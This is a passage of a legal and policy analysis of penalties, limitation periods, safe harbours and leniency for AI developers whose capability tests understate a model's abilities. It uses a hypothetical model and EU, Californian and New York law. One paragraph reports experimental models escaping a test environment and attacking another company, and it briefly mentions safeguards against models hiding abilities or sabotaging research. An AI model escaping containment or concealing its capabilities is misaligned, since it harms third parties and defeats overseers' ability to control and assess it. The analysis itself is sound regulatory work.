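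Suppose an engineer at M's developer had written that a larger token budget would probably raise the score to 50%, and a manager had then cancelled the run. That would satisfy both parts of the American test. The company could hardly argue that it cancelled the run to save money, since the run might have cost only about $14,000. EU courts do not have to follow *Global-Tech*, but the engineer's message would be strong evidence of intent in a case under Article 101.

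### False accounts to the Commission

It is unclear whether Article 101 covers a misleading rebuttal, such as one that left out an internal run that reached 50%. The article lets the Commission fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but this wording directly follows a reference to requests under Article 91. On a narrow reading, it covers only answers to those requests. The Commission can avoid this problem by sending M's developer an Article 91 request for every score it recorded before release. If the developer leaves out the 50% run again, the Commission can fine it even on the narrow reading.

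The Commission has punished a similar misstatement under its merger rules. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company €110 million in May 2017, but left the merger approval in place because it had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

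M's developer would be in a similar position if it had told the Commission that M lacked a technical ability while its staff knew otherwise. The cap on such fines is 1% of turnover under the merger rules and 3% under the AI Act.

### The maximum fine for M

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For M's developer, 3% of €3 billion is €90 million. If its turnover had grown to €5 billion by the year before the decision, the maximum would be €150 million. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

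The actual fine could be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Facebook's fine was roughly 0.4% of its 2016 turnover, and the same share for M's developer would be about €13 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

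The duration of the breach depends on when M's stricter status began. If it began on day 344, only the period before release and the weeks after the decision count. Backdating the status would add as many as 344 days, but the Commission would still have to show that the developer was negligent during that time.

### The last day for a fine

Under Article 10 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period runs from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. Under Article 12, the count starts on the next working day.

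In merger cases, EU courts have distinguished instantaneous breaches from continuing ones. Marine Harvest, a Norwegian salmon farmer, bought a controlling stake in a rival before notifying the European Commission, which fined it €20 million. The courts treated the failure to notify in time as an instantaneous breach and completing the purchase without approval as a continuing one. By analogy, filing a misleading rebuttal is probably an instantaneous breach, while failing to carry out a required evaluation is a continuing one that lasts until the developer completes the evaluation.

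The table assumes that day 0 is Tuesday 1 September 2026, that the developer filed its rebuttal that day, and that it completes a proper evaluation on day 393.

| Breach | Conduct ends | Last day for a fine | Last day if the Commission keeps restarting the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single act: filing a misleading rebuttal | 1 September 2026 | 2 September 2031 | 2 September 2036 |
| Continuing breach: no proper evaluation | 29 September 2027 | 30 September 2032 | 30 September 2037 |

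The Commission restarts the five-year period whenever it takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information, asking for access to the model or opening proceedings. If it sent M's developer a request on 1 June 2027, it could fine the developer for the filing until 2 June 2032. It can restart the period repeatedly, but only up to ten years in total. Time spent on a court challenge to the Commission's decision does not count.

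The Regulation does not delay the start of the period until the Commission discovers the breach. If M's developer hid the 50% run and nobody found it before September 2031, the Commission could no longer fine the developer for the filing. It would instead have to argue that leaving a false account uncorrected is a continuing breach. The developer would reply that the act of supplying information is complete on the day it files the document, and the merger cases support the developer's position.

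Closing a case protects a developer less than the passage of time does. Article 6 lets the Commission reopen proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks in the EU have changed significantly. Suppose the Commission opened a case against M's developer on day 400 and closed it on day 500 after accepting that the test had been careful. If an engineer sent the Commission records of the 50% run on day 900, it could reopen the case. A better elicitation method that revealed a serious new risk could also justify reopening the case, though it would not make the original test negligent.

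### Products that avoid the high-risk rules

The AI Act deals more directly with deliberate misclassification of AI systems than of AI models. A system can count as "high-risk" because of its use, for instance in recruitment or education. Article 6(3) lets providers exempt systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A company might claim that its recruitment tool only sorts applications into folders when it actually ranks candidates.

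Article 80 of the EU AI Act applies when a national authority finds that a system its provider classified as not high-risk is in fact high-risk. The authority must order the provider to bring the system into compliance and can set a deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake faces a fine if it misses that deadline, while one that misclassified the system to escape the high-risk requirements faces a fine even if it complies in time. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

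Article 80 therefore gives honest providers time to correct a mistake before any fine, but Article 101 does not guarantee M's developer that time. Article 80 has had little practical effect so far because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. It also concerns a product's purpose more than its capability, so a hidden test score would seldom decide a case.

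### California and New York

California's SB 53 penalizes developers for making false statements and breaking their commitments, but sets no general standard for how well they must test. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

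The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, five times as many as M used. If M's training had exceeded that limit, its developer would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. A claim based on the 22%, such as that M could give no serious help with a cyber-attack, would then have been a statement about catastrophic risk.

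SB 53 exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that tested carefully would meet both conditions. If a developer honestly believed the result of a careless test, its statement might still be unreasonable, and if it avoided a revealing test, its statement would probably not be in good faith. Careless testing could also violate the developer's own framework, but only if the developer had committed to better testing in it, so a vague framework leaves less for a court to enforce.

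*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies to the largest developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no penalty under this section. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

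New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute threshold, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception as California's law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

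New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including how it assesses dangerous capabilities, while California has no such wording. This could matter in a dispute about testing, because a developer that has to describe its testing in detail makes more specific promises, which a court can more easily compare with what the developer did.

The federal government may still override both laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive federal AI bill, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November 2026 (Barmann, *California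 AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 concerned a finding that a model was below a threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's own risk levels and safeguards. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, *Fortune*).

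OpenAI denied any breach. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

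A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If it required the safeguards for every model with a high cyber rating, OpenAI broke its commitment whatever the autonomy tests showed. If it required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, as OpenAI argues, the case depends on OpenAI's finding that the model was below the autonomy threshold. A later test that found long-range autonomy in the same weights would then help the Midas Project, though OpenAI could still argue that its original statement was honest and reasonable. OpenAI disclosed the limits of its tests, which supports its claim of good faith. Its position on the wording is weaker because it clarified the framework only in the safety report it released with the model.

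The Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had brought no public case over GPT-5.3-Codex. California law generally allows one year to sue over penalties owed to the state. If that limit applies and the alleged breach was a single act, the deadline falls in early February 2027.

The Midas Project has since made a simpler allegation. In May, OpenAI promised in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview and final versions, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident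 that it complied with SB 53, and that the second framework explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements. A court could decide this dispute without testing any model, by checking whether the published documents include the tiers. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

California has used other laws against OpenAI. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, and OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Attorney General served a subpoena on the company in September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and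 sued it on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, did not follow its internal policies, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Barmann, OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

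California's unfair-competition law can produce much larger penalties than SB 53. It allows at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, or $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The law has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a developer that misled Californians about a model of M's size.

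### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The best-known case of a company misrepresenting test results involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully activated the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of the affected cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

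As with M, outsiders got a different result by changing the test. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta that had passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. The researchers published their findings in May 2014 without accusing anyone of fraud, since a different test can give a different result for innocent reasons.

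Volkswagen exploited that uncertainty for more than a year. It blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. M's developer could also dispute the outsiders' method for months. The regulator would need internal records as well as a better test to tell fraud from honest disagreement.

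Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. The obstruction charge concerned employees who had destroyed documents. The company paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. In a separate 2016 settlement, it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their owners.

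In 2018, German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion, treating the company's own fault as a failure of supervision. Only €5 million of the fine was punishment, the legal maximum for negligence. The other €995 million took away the economic benefit of selling the cars. Article 101 has no separate power to recover profits, so the Commission would have to include any such amount in its fine for M, which is capped at €90 million.

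The $4.3 billion in US penalties was a little under 2% of Volkswagen's 2016 turnover, below the AI Act's 3% maximum. But the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in total, or about 14% of a year's turnover, mostly through buy-backs, repairs and compensation. The same share of turnover for M's developer would be over €400 million. US courts also sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for seven years, while Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only against the provider.

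## Protection for developers who tested in good faith

A developer accused of careless testing could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised procedure. In the EU, that procedure is the voluntary Code of Practice. Following the Code helps a developer show that it met its duties and may reduce a fine, but it does not prevent the developer's model from being classified as a systemic risk.

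### What following the Code is worth

The Code serves mainly as evidence. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let providers rely on it to show that they meet the duties in Articles 53(1) and 55(1). The European Commission promises in its guidelines that when it supervises providers that have committed to the Code, it will focus on whether they follow it. Other providers must show compliance another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and access to their models.

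The Commission can still find the evidence inadequate. Under the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If M's developer carried out every measure but ran a weak evaluation, the Commission could find a breach of Article 55.

A presumption of conformity would protect the developer better, because the Commission would have to start by assuming that the developer had met its duties. Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards give this presumption. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Code is a substitute until they exist.

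According to the guidelines, the Commission may also treat commitments that a provider has "implemented" in line with the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine, so signing the Code without following it should not help. The guidelines do not specify how large the reduction would be.

None of this affects M's classification or the provider's rebuttal, which fall under Articles 51 and 52. A signatory cannot use the Code to prove that the information in its rebuttal was complete.

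However, the Code could help M's developer if the Commission backdated M's status. The safety chapter stops applying to M when the Commission accepts the rebuttal, but the guidelines let providers voluntarily apply the chapter's commitments to models not classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers this option to providers with no systemic-risk model in development or planned, and asks them to name the models they want to include. If M's developer had done this, it could show that it met the Article 55 duties throughout the 344 days when it seemed to have none. But it would have had to do the work that its rebuttal excused it from, so the option will mostly appeal to developers that doubt their own test results.

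### The good-faith policy for early signatories

When the Code came out in July 2025, the AI Office accepted that signatories would need time to implement it, especially its cybersecurity measures. According to the FAQ, if a signatory does not implement all its commitments immediately after signing, the office will not necessarily treat it as having broken them. The office will instead consider the signatory to be acting in good faith and help it comply.

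The FAQ gives no end date for this policy, but under the guidelines it effectively ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. The duties had applied for a year by then, so early signatories had only a year without fines.

The policy would not have helped M's developer much in any case, because it excused signatories for being slow to introduce the Code's measures, not for testing carelessly after introducing them.

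The Code itself also contains two smaller allowances. A signatory may send its Model Report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The second allowance is for a signatory that skipped some testing because its model seemed no more dangerous than an accepted reference model. If the reference model later loses that status, for instance because a new test reveals a serious risk, the signatory has six months to find another or do the testing it skipped.

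In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still provided the July 2025 text. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office will invite signatories to sign any new version, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It names xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not show which of the 21 signed that chapter, which is optional for companies without a systemic-risk model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

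### What Appendix 3 requires of a tester

Appendix 3 of the Code requires elicitation to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best "at any given point in time". A developer therefore cannot defend a small token budget just by showing that its competitors used the same one. A less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

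Testers have to match both the skill of likely misusers and the way customers are expected to use the model. If programmers already run similar models in scaffolds that let the models work for hours, a single-prompt test is not enough.

The appendix does not specify how capable the likely misusers are. The Code's security rules describe a typical non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That €1 million would pay for more than 70 runs of a $14,000 test of M. If the same description applied to misuse, M's developer could not argue that its test budget matched what misusers could spend.

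The appendix also calls for the testing team to have at least 20 business days for most evaluations and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Testers should have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible and, where appropriate, access to its internal workings. Suitable staff might have a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field.

Qualified outsiders usually have to test the model too. A signatory that cannot find any must count the missing outside test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

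### Records that would prove it

A signatory's Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with how the testers elicited and scored the answers. M's developer would have had to include any internal run that reached 50%. The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples will often miss a problem. If a software bug spoiled 10% of M's answers, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled answer (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 would have a more than 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples later, so a developer needs to keep every transcript.

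Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. If M came out on 1 September 2026, its developer could destroy the descriptions in September 2036. But if the Commission kept restarting the limitation period, it could fine the developer for a continuing breach until 30 September 2037. A developer that wants to rely on its records should keep them at least until then.

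The Code also requires signatories to record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a method, but sets no explicit period for keeping those records. These records could matter more than the scores in a dispute about negligence, because they show why the developer thought its token budget was large enough.

Other records would also help. A digital fingerprint of the weights would prove that the outsiders tested the same model. A dated list of the methods the testers considered and rejected would show what they knew at the time, and a log of cancelled runs would help answer a charge that they had avoided a revealing test. If the developer left copies with an outside party before release, it could use them to rebut a later accusation that it had rewritten its records.

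### Safe harbours in US states

A safe harbour protects developers from some or all penalties if they met stated conditions. Texas, California and Illinois have each considered or passed a law with some form of this protection.

| Law or bill | Condition | Protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | The company discovers its own violation in one of several listed ways | No liability under the act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
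| California SB 813, March 2025 version | An approved private body has certified the model | A defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Legislators removed the defence |
| California SB 813, final version | An auditor has checked the model against an identified standard | A court can consider the audit, but it does not decide the case | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
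| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer published a safety protocol, followed it and published a report | No liability for the largest harms unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Returned to committee on 22 May 2026 |

The Texas law mainly bans building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing or feedback from others. It can also escape liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest generative-AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, or with another recognised framework.

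NIST's guidance covers how to organise risk management but does not set token budgets or numbers of attempts for tests, so a company could follow it and still test a model lightly. The safe harbour would rarely matter for M anyway, because the law has no capability threshold and its main bans depend on what a developer intended.

California's SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which private bodies approved by the Attorney General would certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model could defeat most claims for injury or property damage. In its analysis, the committee objected that people who cannot be sued have less reason to take care, and that injured people would bear losses they had not caused.

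Legislators weakened this protection in stages. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a later version gave certified developers only a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut. Legislators had apparently removed the presumption by January 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that an AI model caused harm. Audits are voluntary, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for approving specialist audit organisations.

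The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected even careless developers. It removed liability for anything short of recklessness in cases of harm such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill, which OpenAI backed, was very weak and unlikely to pass.

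A developer that had written a similar safety protocol could also have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the Code. Agreeing to the Code would then have protected a developer better in Illinois than in the EU, where it is only evidence.

The bill also waived its publication requirements if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer could therefore have qualified for protection based on a below-threshold finding that nobody had published. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee in May without voting on it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

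The Illinois legislature passed another bill, SB 315, and sent it to the governor in June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" in the bill, but this only lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard and doesn't excuse a poor test. The bill is stricter than California's and New York's laws in requiring yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

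### Protecting a procedure or a reasonable result

SB 3444 would have protected developers who followed a procedure. Under this approach, a developer knows on the day of release whether it is protected, and a better test invented a year later does not change that. However, the developer can choose a procedure that is unlikely to find much, especially if it writes the procedure itself.

Lawmakers could instead protect a developer that reasonably concluded its model was below the threshold, much as California's SB 53 protects statements made in good faith. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability merely by following a testing routine, but the developer cannot be sure it is protected until a regulator or court has reviewed the evidence.

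The two approaches can be combined. A developer that followed an approved procedure could keep its protection until it had a specific reason to doubt the result. For example, if an engineer warned that the test's token budget was too small, the developer would lose its protection unless it investigated the warning.

Someone also has to judge whether the procedure was good enough. Private auditors doing this would depend on fees from the companies they assess. SB 813 allows auditors to charge market rates but bans fees that depend on the outcome. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, had hoped to become a certifier under the original version.

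There may also be too few qualified auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes industry groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures. Those groups opposed a related bill on auditors, so they had a reason to stress the problem. But a safe harbour based on audits would be of little use if auditors disagreed about what makes a good test.

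The judge must also know which date's methods to apply. The Code's reference to best practice "at any given point in time" suggests that the judge should assess M's pre-release test by the methods known at the time. But signatories have to update their Model Reports when testing methods improve materially. If a developer had voluntarily kept M under the Code, the judge would therefore apply the old methods to its original test and the new methods to what it did after they appeared.

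Under the original SB 813, the defence applied only if the model was certified on the date of the injury. If a certifier had approved M on day 0 and withdrawn its approval on day 330, the developer would have had a defence against a claim for an injury on day 200 but not for one on day 340. A certifier could therefore have withdrawn approval after a contradicting result without removing the developer's defence for earlier injuries. The Attorney General could also have removed a certifier whose methods had become obsolete.

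### Hindsight in judging tests

A person who knows that M later scored 55% will probably find it hard to judge the original test fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects legal judgments. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants got similar evidence but learned that a flood had happened. Most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

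Regulators could reduce the problem by hiding the later result from the people who judge the original test. For example, the AI Office could send outside experts the test plans for M and several similar models without telling them which model later produced a contradictory result. If the experts rated M's plan as highly as the others, it would be hard to call the developer careless. This would work best when the dispute had received little publicity, because the experts might recognise a well-known case.

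However, a later result that contradicts the first test is evidence about that test's quality. Suppose 100 developers have models with a dangerous capability, and 20 of them test carelessly. If careless tests miss the capability 60% of the time and careful ones miss it 10% of the time, 12 careless developers and 8 careful ones will miss it. A contradicting result would raise the chance that a developer had been careless from 20% to 60%. That would justify an investigation, but 40% of the developers under investigation would have tested carefully.

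### The risk of freezing the test

One objection to safe harbours is that a fixed checklist discourages developers from improving their tests. If lawmakers had written a checklist in 2025 that set a test budget of 2 million tokens, a developer could still claim protection in 2027 for a test that researchers knew by then was too small. Going beyond the checklist would cost money and might reveal a capability that brought stricter duties.

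Lawmakers can respond by updating the checklist. An earlier version of SB 813 would have required a commission to review its standards at least once a year and publish the date of each revision. The final law requires only "regular" reviews of the criteria for auditors. Even a yearly review might be too slow for AI testing, and the Code has a two-year review cycle.

A broad standard such as "state of the art" does not need constant revision, but it gives developers less certainty because they may disagree with the regulator about what it requires. The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for abilities that no one has listed in advance, to limit the risk that developers treat testing as a checklist.

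Another option is a rule that adjusts to the model by requiring testers to keep doubling the token budget until the score stops rising or they reach a budget that likely misusers could not afford. At the rate in AISI's illustration, six doublings from 2 million tokens would raise M's score from 22% to about 54%. Attempting each of 100 tasks once at every budget would cost about $5,000 in total at AISI's average costs.

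This rule would have come close to the outsiders' result without anyone having to predict the right budget. It would not help if the improvement came from a new kind of scaffold or training method, so the checklist would still need some revision.

### M's developer on two sets of records

Suppose M's developer had signed the safety chapter and reported a best score of 22%. In one case it kept thorough records, and in the other it did little testing and kept few records.

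| | Adequate records | Inadequate records |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Raised in steps to 128 million, with no gain after 16 million | 2 million, with no explanation |
| Attempts | Five at each task | One at each task |
| Methods | Three scaffolds and fine-tuning, with reasons for rejecting others | One default scaffold |
| Time | 25 business days | 4 business days |
| Evidence kept | All transcripts, a list of fixed bugs and an outside evaluator's report | The final score and five samples |

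Suppose the developer has the adequate records and the outsiders reached 55% with a technique first published on day 200. The Commission could still put M in the systemic-risk class, but it would have little basis for fining the developer over the original test. The records show that the developer looked for the most likely sources of a higher score and stopped when the score stopped rising. If the developer had voluntarily kept M under the Code, the Commission could still ask what the developer did between days 200 and 270.

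Suppose the developer's records are inadequate and the outsiders' tests differed only in using a larger token budget. If M was released on 1 September 2026, AISI had published its evidence for large budgets more than five months earlier. The developer would probably be found negligent, and signing the Code would not reduce its fine because it had not followed Appendix 3. Having signed might even count against the developer, since it could hardly claim not to have known the standard.

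The case is harder if the developer tested badly but the outsiders used the technique from day 200. The Commission could still fine the developer, because Article 55 requires a proper evaluation whatever the result. But the fine should probably be smaller, because a careful test before release would also have produced 22%, so the carelessness did not cause the wrong finding or affect M's classification on day 0.

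## Leniency for developers who report their own mistakes

M's developer is better placed than any outsider to discover that M's 22% score was wrong, because it has the weights, the original transcripts and the people who ran the test. But retesting M can create evidence against the developer, which has nothing to report if it doesn't retest. If M scores 55% on day 200, the developer must notify the Commission again, M may enter the stricter class, and both the AI Office and people suing the company can ask for the score.

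Companies that might be breaking pollution rules face the same problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) point out in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that a company needs a reason to check whether it complies as well as a reason to comply. Heavy fines encourage compliance but can discourage checking, because the company fears regulators will use its findings against it. Some regulators therefore offer leniency, a reduced penalty for a company that finds and reports its own error.

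### What AI law offers now

Article 101 of the AI Act sets no fixed reduction in fines for self-reporting. The Commission can take a report into account when it decides what fine is proportionate, but a developer cannot know in advance how much reporting would reduce the fine. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities over AI systems, does require those authorities to consider whether the company itself notified them of the breach.

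SB 53 and the RAISE Act also set no penalty reduction for developers who report their own mistakes, though the Attorney General can choose not to sue. The Texas safe harbour protects companies that discover their own violations, but it would rarely matter for M.

The Commission already offers cartel members fixed reductions in fines. The first to report the cartel can escape a fine entirely, and the next can get 30% to 50% off. This works partly because each member worries that another will report first. M's developer has no accomplices, but it might worry that outside testers will report first.

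### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a general leniency scheme, the Audit Policy, since 1995. The current version, EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil penalty into two parts. One takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, and the other, the "gravity-based" part, punishes it. The EPA waives the whole punitive part if the company meets nine conditions:

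1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system.
2. It found it voluntarily, not through monitoring that the law requires.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before a regulator, whistleblower or other outsider exposed the problem.
5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or gave notice that it needed longer, and remedied any harm.
6. It agreed to prevent a recurrence.
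7. It had no similar violation at the same site in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach a court order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery, for example because an employee noticed the violation by chance, still gets 75% off the punitive part of the penalty. Two decades later, the EPA was still offering the full waiver to companies that met all nine conditions (EPA, 2021).

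The EPA can always recover the money a company gained by complying late, so that the company doesn't profit from the delay. ChemDesign, a chemical manufacturer in Massachusetts, reported its own eight violations of hazardous-waste law and paid $13,829, the amount it had gained. It could otherwise have faced proposed penalties of up to $500,000, according to the EPA's *Fitchburg Manufacturer Saves Up to $500,000 by Reporting Its Own Violations* (1999).

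The 21-day period starts when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. Managers therefore cannot delay the deadline by leaving an unfavorable result with the engineer who found it. If the company is unsure whether there was a violation, the EPA recommends that it report anyway and let the authorities decide.

### The 1991 programme for unreported chemical studies

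US chemical companies must immediately tell the EPA about new information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991, the agency suspected that some companies had withheld animal studies showing tumours or birth defects because they did not consider the evidence conclusive. Companies replied that the very high penalties for late reporting discouraged them from searching their old files.

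The EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up had to search its records and hand over every reportable study. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A senior official had to certify that the final report was complete, and the ordinary penalties still applied to any study the company left out.

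At first, companies had to accept that each study they submitted was a violation. After industry objected, the EPA let them submit studies without admitting or denying this, and agreed to count everything they submitted as a single prior violation. It also moved the closing date from October 1991 to February 1992, according to EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991).

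The programme drew 123 companies and about 10,500 submissions, according to the EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*. That is about 42% of the 25,222 notices the agency received under the same duty between 1977 and December 2025, a total given in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. But the EPA did not announce the final settlements until October 1996.

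The cap probably explains part of the response. The average participant made about 85 submissions, which would have cost $510,000 at the lower rate. At that rate, a company reached the cap with its 167th study and paid nothing for further ones, so it then had no reason to hold back even trivial studies. The EPA worried about encouraging a "data dump".

Hewlett-Packard made a similar deal after the EPA accused it of breaking chemical rules in 1998. It agreed to audit its other facilities, with its penalties capped at $600,000. It then submitted nine substantial-risk reports, each of which would have been a million-dollar case without the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

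Regulators also need enough staff to read the reports. The EPA later had to assemble a team to clear a backlog of about 3,000 substantial-risk submissions, and the team flagged 920 as high interest. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could easily build up a backlog too.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, the US space agency, which cannot punish the people who report. NASA analyses the reports for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

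NASA first checks whether a report describes a crime or an accident, and passes on any that do with the names included. It removes identifying details from all other reports. It returns a time-stamped strip to the sender as a receipt and keeps no copy of the strip.

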